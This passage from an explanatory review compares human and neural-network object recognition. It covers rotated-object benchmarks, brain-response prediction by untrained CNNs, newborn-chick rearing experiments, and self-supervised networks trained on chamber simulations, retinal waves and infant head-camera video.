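The networks did well on upright objects, so the computer-made images themselves were not the problem. The choice of rotated images did lower their scores, however, because almost half had already fooled another network, EfficientNet. The five vision networks averaged 54.2% on those images and 80.0% on the rest. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, so weighting the two groups to match would give the five networks about 76%, if the selected images are typical. People with unlimited time would still score far higher.

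All the models tested have since been superseded, but Gemini 1.5 Flash already nearly matched people. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may benefit from considering the two labels while interpreting the picture, which ordinary classifiers cannot do. Claude could do the same and still did poorly, so access to the labels is not enough. Gemini may also have trained on different data. Its result shows that trained networks need not fall far behind people on this test.

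### What people might do with extra time

The human advantage over the five vision networks nearly disappeared when people saw the rotated objects for only 40 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues discuss several ways the brain might use more time. It may need longer to gather enough evidence, since different kinds of visual information reach the cortex at different times and the signals are noisy. Or later visual areas may send signals back to earlier ones, allowing the brain to revise its first interpretation. Research suggests visual signals travel mostly forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds, and that masks interrupt the feedback that follows.

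People might also move their eyes to inspect different parts of the object, or draw on brain areas involved in memory and attention. These processes probably start after about 150 milliseconds, too late to explain the improvement from 69.8% to 88.4% between the two brief exposures. They could have contributed to the further rise to 98.9% in the untimed test. The procedure may also have helped, because people in that test saw the labels alongside the image and had already seen each image once. Ollikka and colleagues expect that this earlier glimpse had a negligible effect.

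The five vision networks process every image in a fixed number of steps, so they cannot spend longer on a difficult one. This does not necessarily mean that they need feedback connections. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn against such inferences, because a mechanism that is sufficient for a task may not be necessary. Their case study of visual reasoning found that feedback may be unnecessary, contrary to earlier suggestions.

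People under time pressure also made different mistakes from the networks. To compare two observers, Ollikka and colleagues counted how often both were right or both were wrong, and corrected for chance with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent observers with 70% accuracy would both be right on 49% of images and both wrong on 9%, so their expected agreement is 58%. If they agreed on 79%, κ would be 0.5. Although people and networks had similar accuracy, the networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's errors. For example, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised its overall structure. People often misidentified a jellyfish after a brief glimpse, but the networks did not, because they could use the fine pattern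 on its surface.

### Predicting brain responses

Researchers also compare networks with the brain directly. They show both the same images, then combine the network's features to predict the response of a neuron or a small region of the brain:

predicted response = w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x).

Here f₁(x) to fₙ(x) are the network's features for image x. The researchers choose the weights w₁ to wₙ to fit the brain's responses to some images and test the predictions on others. The network's own weights stay fixed, so the method also works for untrained networks.

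In a 2025 study, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner used this method to see what architecture can achieve without training. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they greatly increased the number of features in the last layer of fully connected networks, transformers and CNNs with random weights. All three predicted brain responses better as they grew wider, but the CNNs improved far more. Some of them rivalled a trained AlexNet at predicting responses in monkey IT. In people, the best came close to AlexNet in early visual areas and reached about 70% of its performance in later ones.

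The CNNs' advantage depended on locality. Scrambling the pixels so that each filter covered scattered points made the predictions worse and reduced the benefit of extra width. Removing the nonlinear step also hurt performance. But the best untrained CNN was far worse than AlexNet at classifying scenes, so features that predict brain responses well can still be poor for recognition.

Other studies also found that training matters more for later visual areas. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) found that an untrained network predicted V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained one did, but predicted IT, a later area, worse. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reproduced the V1 result but found no clear difference in IT. Its correlations were tiny (0.053 for the untrained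 network in V1). *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) found that, during training, networks came to resemble early brain responses first and needed considerably more data to resemble later ones.

Among trained networks, architecture makes much less difference. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared 224 models. CNNs and transformers predicted brain responses about equally well when other factors were the same, and the choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect. This is compatible with the results of Kazemian and colleagues, because convolution gives an untrained network an advantage that a transformer can match through training, as it does in recognising photographs.

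### Why a good prediction does not show innateness

Conwell and colleagues found that many models predicted the brain about equally well despite clear differences in their internal representations. They suspect that the standard methods are too flexible. For example, suppose a neuron's response to a chair is 2 whether the chair is on the left or the right. A network with one position-invariant feature, equal to 1 in both cases, predicts the neuron perfectly with a weight of 2. Another network, with separate features for a chair on the left and a chair on the right, predicts it just as well with a weight of 2 on each, because the fitted weights add the invariance that its features lack.

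A good score may also reflect features that nearly all networks share. Chen and Bonner (2025) found in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that the features most similar to those in the human brain were the ones that networks with different architectures, tasks and training data had all learned. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its measured similarity to the brain. A score that reflects shared features is weak evidence about which starting structure a brain or a network needs.

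Flexibility doesn't fully explain the results, since Kazemian and colleagues' fully connected networks performed much worse than CNNs with equally many features. This is good evidence that local, repeated filters can produce some brain-like features before any learning from images. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports that, after an automatic architecture search, CNNs with random weights matched brain responses better than trained classifiers did. But the search selected architectures for their similarity to the brain, so information from adult brains shaped the wiring.

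Genes and decades of visual experience both shape an adult brain, so its responses alone cannot show where its structure came from. If an untrained CNN predicted those responses perfectly, that would show that convolutional wiring could be enough to produce such features, but a brain might still learn them. Ingrosso and Goldt's fully connected network, for instance, learned filters from images alone that were much like a CNN's.

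## How newborn animals and infants come to recognise objects

To find out where invariance comes from, researchers need to control what an animal sees from its first moment of sight. Nobody can do this with human babies, but domestic chicks walk on the day they hatch and can grow up without a parent. They also imprint, meaning that in their first days they become attached to an object they see, normally their mother, and then try to stay near it. An experimenter can therefore test which of two objects a chick recognises by recording where it spends its time.

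### Chicks raised with one object

For *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, Wood (2013) hatched 35 chicks in darkness and used night vision goggles to move each one into its own white chamber with a screen at either end. During the first week, the only object in the chamber was a computer-generated shape on one of the screens. It rocked through 60° every six seconds, so a chick that saw its front never saw its back. The chicks couldn't see other sides by walking around, because the object was a picture on a flat screen.

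In the second week, the screens showed the familiar object and a new one of similar size and colour for 20 minutes every hour. The familiar object appeared in 12 ranges of views, 11 of them new to the chick. The new object always appeared from the angles at which the chick had grown up seeing its own object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. In most trials the new object was the closer match pixel by pixel, so a chick that relied on such matching would have scored below the chance level of 50%. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) report in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* that the chicks scored 79% on familiar views and 69% on new ones.

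The chicks recognised the object at unseen rotations in depth, but they scored lower on new views, so the invariance was incomplete. Wood concluded that machinery for invariant recognition is "an inherent feature of the newborn brain". Later experiments gave chicks even less to learn from. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) found that three images of an object, 15° apart, were enough for invariant recognition. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* reports that chicks raised with one object on one background all recognised it against new backgrounds and from new angles.

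However, chicks do not learn to recognise objects from every kind of visual experience. Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, compared 11 chicks raised with a shaded object and 12 raised with a line drawing of it. They tested each group with the kind of picture it had been raised with. All 11 chicks raised with the shaded object recognised it across views. The chicks raised with the line drawing performed at chance overall, despite more than 100 hours with it, and only four of those chicks did better than chance. Showing other chicks a drawing that rotated through a full circle did not solve the problem.

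How an object moves also affects how well chicks recognise it. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies in which chicks formed distorted representations of an object that moved too fast, and failed to recognise it from new viewpoints if it moved jerkily. A fully formed innate invariance should not depend on how the first object moves, so these failures suggest that chicks learn from the sequence of images, although an innate mechanism might also need suitable input to start working.

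### Why the order of images helps

Because successive images usually show the same object, a learner that looks for slowly changing properties of its input can discover identity without labels.

Slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski published in 2002, turns this idea into a training objective. For images x₁, x₂ and so on in order of time, it chooses a function f that minimises

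average of (f(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ))²,

on condition that the outputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without that condition, the best solution would be a constant output, which never changes but is useless.

Suppose a film has six frames, with a chair on the left, in the middle and on the right, and then a table in the same three places. An output that signals identity is 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1. It changes once, by 2, so its squared changes add up to 4. An output that signals position is −1.22, 0, 1.22, −1.22, 0, 1.22, and its squared changes add up to 12. Both have the required mean and variance, so the objective selects identity, which has the smaller sum. But if objects replaced one another at every frame while staying in the same place, the same rule would select position.

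In 2008, Li and DiCarlo swapped one object for another during a monkey's eye movements. The monkey saw two different objects in succession, where it would normally see two views of the same object, and after about an hour its neurons' preferences had measurably changed. In a follow-up, *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, they found that experience can also reshape neurons' tolerance to changes in size.

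Those monkeys already had mature visual systems, so the experiments show that the order of images can alter an existing invariance, but not that it built it. Giulio Matteucci and Davide Zoccolan tested development more directly in 2020 by raising young rats on films with the frames in scrambled order. The rats developed fewer complex cells, which respond to an edge anywhere within a small region, and those that did develop worked less well. Simple cells, which respond to an edge at one exact place, developed normally. Continuity in time therefore seems to matter for building tolerance to small shifts, but not for learning to detect edges. This is good causal evidence, but it concerns an early stage of vision, not the recognition of whole objects.

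Tomaso Poggio, who worked with Leibo and colleagues on stored templates, has developed a theory of how a brain could use such continuity. In this theory, a young animal watches a few objects move, and its cells store the successive frames as templates. Because the frames arrive close together in time, the brain can group them without any innate description of the movement. A cell at a later stage then compares a new image with every template in a group and pools the results, so its response changes little when an object moves in that way.

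The theory does not easily explain how a chick that has seen an object over a 60° range of views recognises its other sides, because templates for rotation in depth work only for objects of similar shape. Pandey, Lee and colleagues suggest that chicks may rely on small features that remain recognisable when the view changes. Choosing between two objects does not require a complete three-dimensional model of either.

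### Networks trained in the same chambers

If a network without innate knowledge of objects could learn the task from the same images, the chicks' success would no longer prove that they are born with such knowledge. An early study, *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021), did not test this because its networks were trained on all 24 animations of the two objects, including those the chicks saw only in the test. Later studies trained each network on a single object in a single range of views.

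Researchers built copies of the chambers in a video game engine and recorded what a camera on a simulated animal would capture as it moved around. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood trained ResNet-18, a CNN, on 10,000 such images for each rearing condition. The networks learned without labels, and those trained with the best methods performed about as well as the chicks.

In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) did the same with vision transformers, which have less built-in spatial structure. Each transformer received 80,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, cut into patches of 8 by 8. The networks ranged from 5.8 million to 59.4 million weights. They learned from the order of the images alone, without altered copies, by reducing

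−log[(e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)) / Σₖ e^(sₖ/τ)].

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the network's description of an image is to its descriptions of the next two images, and the sum runs over all the other images in the same training batch. The parameter τ was 0.5. Three successive frames cover about 300 milliseconds, roughly how long neurons keep firing after an image appears.

Suppose a batch contains an image, its two successors and two unrelated images. If the image's similarity is 1 to its successors and 0 to the unrelated images, the loss is 0.13. If the network gives every image the same description, all the similarities are equal and the loss rises to 0.69. Minimising the loss therefore trains the network to group images that are close in time and separate them from the rest.

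The transformers matched or exceeded the chicks' accuracy, except that the smallest did worse than the others. More images improved the results, and larger transformers did not need more images than smaller ones. A 10-layer CNN trained with the same objective was 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the transformers. Pandey, Wood and Wood think its built-in spatial structure may explain the difference.

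Pandey and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this performance came from training. The table shows how accurately CNNs of different depths distinguished the two objects in views held out of the test set-up.

| Network | Learned from | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 4 layers | Order of images | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| CNN, 10 layers | Altered copies | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| CNN, 34 layers | Altered copies | 76.1% | 80.3% |

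Deeper CNNs performed much better than shallower ones before training, so architecture alone contributed a lot. But in this experiment, training largely made up for weaker built-in structure. The shallowest CNN began near chance and still learned the task, and the network with the best final result had started 16 points behind the deepest.

Pandey, Lee, Wood and colleagues withdrew the 2013 conclusion. They now argue that the newborn brain starts with a general system for learning from how things change over time.

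### Whether the comparison is fair

The percentages for chicks and networks measure different things. The chicks were scored on where they chose to go. The networks produced only a description of each image, and the researchers trained a linear readout (a weighted sum with a threshold) to name the object from that description. In the main test, they trained the readout on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of views and tested it on the remaining one. The chicks had no labels and had not seen the second object before the tests began.

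An untrained 34-layer CNN with a trained readout scored 76.1%, higher than the chicks' 69% on new views. Matching the chicks' score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned invariance. A trained network's improvement over its untrained version is better evidence, because both have the same kind of readout.

The tests also differed in the views they compared. The readout had to distinguish the two objects in the same held-out range of views, whereas a chick usually had to choose between its own object from a new angle and the wrong object from a familiar one. This choice penalised chicks that relied on raw similarity.

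Pandey, Wood and Wood also tried stricter tests. When they trained the readout on only one range of views, the transformers still performed about as well as the chicks. In another test, they used no labels and trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the one familiar object from the transformer's descriptions. They counted a choice as correct if the decoder reconstructed that object with less error than the new one. The transformers scored 62.1%, clearly above chance but below the chicks. This is the fairest of their comparisons, and it supports a more modest conclusion than the others.

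The simulated movement also gave the networks some help. As the virtual animal walked, a program kept its gaze centred on the object, and at each stop the program turned the animal's head along three axes. This gave the network a steady supply of useful views without it having to find or follow the object. A real chick chooses where to look, and the recordings did not reproduce any particular chick's experience.

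The number of images is also hard to compare. If the brain takes in ten images a second, a chick that sleeps half the time receives about 3 million in its first week, far more than the transformers' 80,000. But the transformers were trained on each image 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations. They did not need a richer environment than the chick's, but it is less clear that they learned as efficiently.

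In results from 2024, networks trained on the order of images did better and worse on the same views as the chicks did, which suggests that they may use similar features. However, other results from that year showed that networks trained on video from head cameras worn by adults did about as well on the test as those trained in the virtual chambers. The head-camera networks had never processed either object before the readout was trained, so success does not require learning about the imprinted object specifically. These networks may have acquired general features, and the readout then learned which of these distinguished the two objects.

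### Simulated chicks that have to act

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, removed the readout. They trained 312 simulated chicks to move around the virtual chambers, with a two-layer CNN for vision and an internal reward for encountering something new. They then tested the simulated chicks as Wood had tested the real ones, by measuring how long each chick stayed near each of the two objects.

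| | Real chicks | Simulated chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to prefer the imprinted object to a blank screen | 100% | 37% |
| Recognised it across new views | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the simulated chicks preferred the wrong object, the one that looked more like the original display. The few successes show that such a system can do the task, but the gap is very large.

Part of the gap may come from the reward for novelty rather than from vision. Rewarding novelty is an odd way to produce attachment to a familiar object, and a simulated chick that has not become attached to an object cannot show that it recognises the object by approaching it. The study is still a useful correction to the readout results, because a newborn chick must be disposed to seek out its object as well as learn what it looks like, and passive training on images leaves out that disposition.

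### Structure before sight

Both the chicks and the CNNs began with some spatial organisation. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone reported that the visual cortex of newborn macaques already contains maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring places in the cortex correspond to neighbouring places on the retina. These maps form a hierarchy of areas and extend into the inferior temporal cortex, where regions specialised for faces appear later.

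Like a CNN, such a layout has local connections and stages that combine information from larger and larger regions. It lacks weight sharing, however, because each part of the cortex has its own connections. A newborn monkey's cortex is therefore more like a locally connected network than a CNN, and its layout does not guarantee invariance to shifts. As Zador argues, genes can specify this kind of wiring through compact rules.

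Some of the organisation may also come from activity in the eye before birth or hatching. Cells in the developing retina fire spontaneously in bursts that spread across it as waves. Only nearby cells fire together, so the waves carry information about the retina's layout even without light.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, asked what a vision transformer could learn from such waves. They generated up to 160,000 images with a simulator, using settings based on recordings from chicks, and trained small transformers on them in their natural order. They then tested the networks on lines and coloured shapes not used in training.

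Before training, the transformers showed no orderly response to the angle of a line. They grouped objects by colour, and their later layers drew on image regions barely larger than those of the early layers. After training, early layers represented lines at similar angles similarly, later layers grouped objects by shape, and each layer drew on larger regions than the one before. More waves strengthened all three effects.

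The result shows that general learning from waves can produce some of the organisation found in newborn brains, but not that real brains acquire it this way. The transformers' patches and shared weights also helped to produce it. A network could have all three properties and still be unable to recognise an object from behind.

### Innate structure or training data

The effects of retinal waves are hard to classify as either learned or built in. Brain connections change in response to the waves, which is learning in the ordinary mechanical sense. But the waves come from the animal's own retina and contain no information about its surroundings. Chicks from the same brood would have much the same waves whatever environment they later hatched into.

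Retinal waves raise a difficulty similar to the one with augmentation, because a genome that produces them supplies knowledge of the retina's layout through the data. The resulting organisation is innate if "innate" means independent of experience of the outside world, but it may not be if the word means present without any learning process. Pandey, Wood and Wood adopt the second definition and count their result in favour of empiricism, but a nativist can accept the same experiment and describe the waves as an inherited training programme.

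The disagreement is partly about words, but the two descriptions suggest different experiments. If waves organise the maps, blocking or altering the waves should change the maps. Research on mice supports a mixed account, in which chemical gradients lay down a coarse map and the waves refine it. Newly hatched chicks that have never seen a face approach face-like patterns, so some visual preferences also precede visual experience. Neither finding implies that chicks hatch with a general ability to recognise objects from any angle.

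### Infants and head cameras

Researchers cannot withhold views of objects from human infants, but they can record what a child sees. In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake published a study of networks, including vision transformers, trained without labels on about 200 hours of video from a camera that one child had worn at intervals over two years. Across a range of visual tasks, the best network averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. Videos from two other children gave similar results.

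A child awake for 11 hours a day accumulates about 8,000 waking hours in two years, so the recordings cover only roughly 2.5% of that time. The study therefore weakens the claim that a child's visual experience is too poor for general learning to work. It is less direct evidence about spatial invariance than the chick experiments, because the child saw most household objects from many sides, and a network can do well on ordinary images without being able to recognise an object from a new side. The tests also relied on labels to read out what the networks had learned.

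A child's video contains many objects and many views of each one. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, found that varied views mattered more than varied objects when vision transformers learned to group new objects by shape. Untrained networks grouped them by colour. After training on adults' head-camera video, all but the smallest grouped them by shape instead. Training in a virtual chick chamber with a single object also produced this switch, but not when the researchers restricted where the simulated animal could look or move.

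However, the training method favoured this outcome. Besides grouping successive images, it randomly changed the colours of 80% of the images and turned 20% grey, which discourages a network from relying on colour. It also cropped every image at random, which encourages tolerance to changes in position and size. The researchers acknowledge this problem and propose that the uneven distribution of light-sensitive cells in the human retina could provide similar variation. They found that passing images through a simulated retina could replace the artificial changes.

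Under that proposal, some of the innate structure is in the eye rather than the brain. In a 2026 talk, Samantha Wood, a co-author of most of the chick and network studies, described the combination as flexible, general networks in "structured, domain-optimized bodies". An animal that turns its head to follow a moving object sees many successive views of it, and its brain can learn from them without innate knowledge of how objects look as they turn. The tendency to follow the object may itself be innate.
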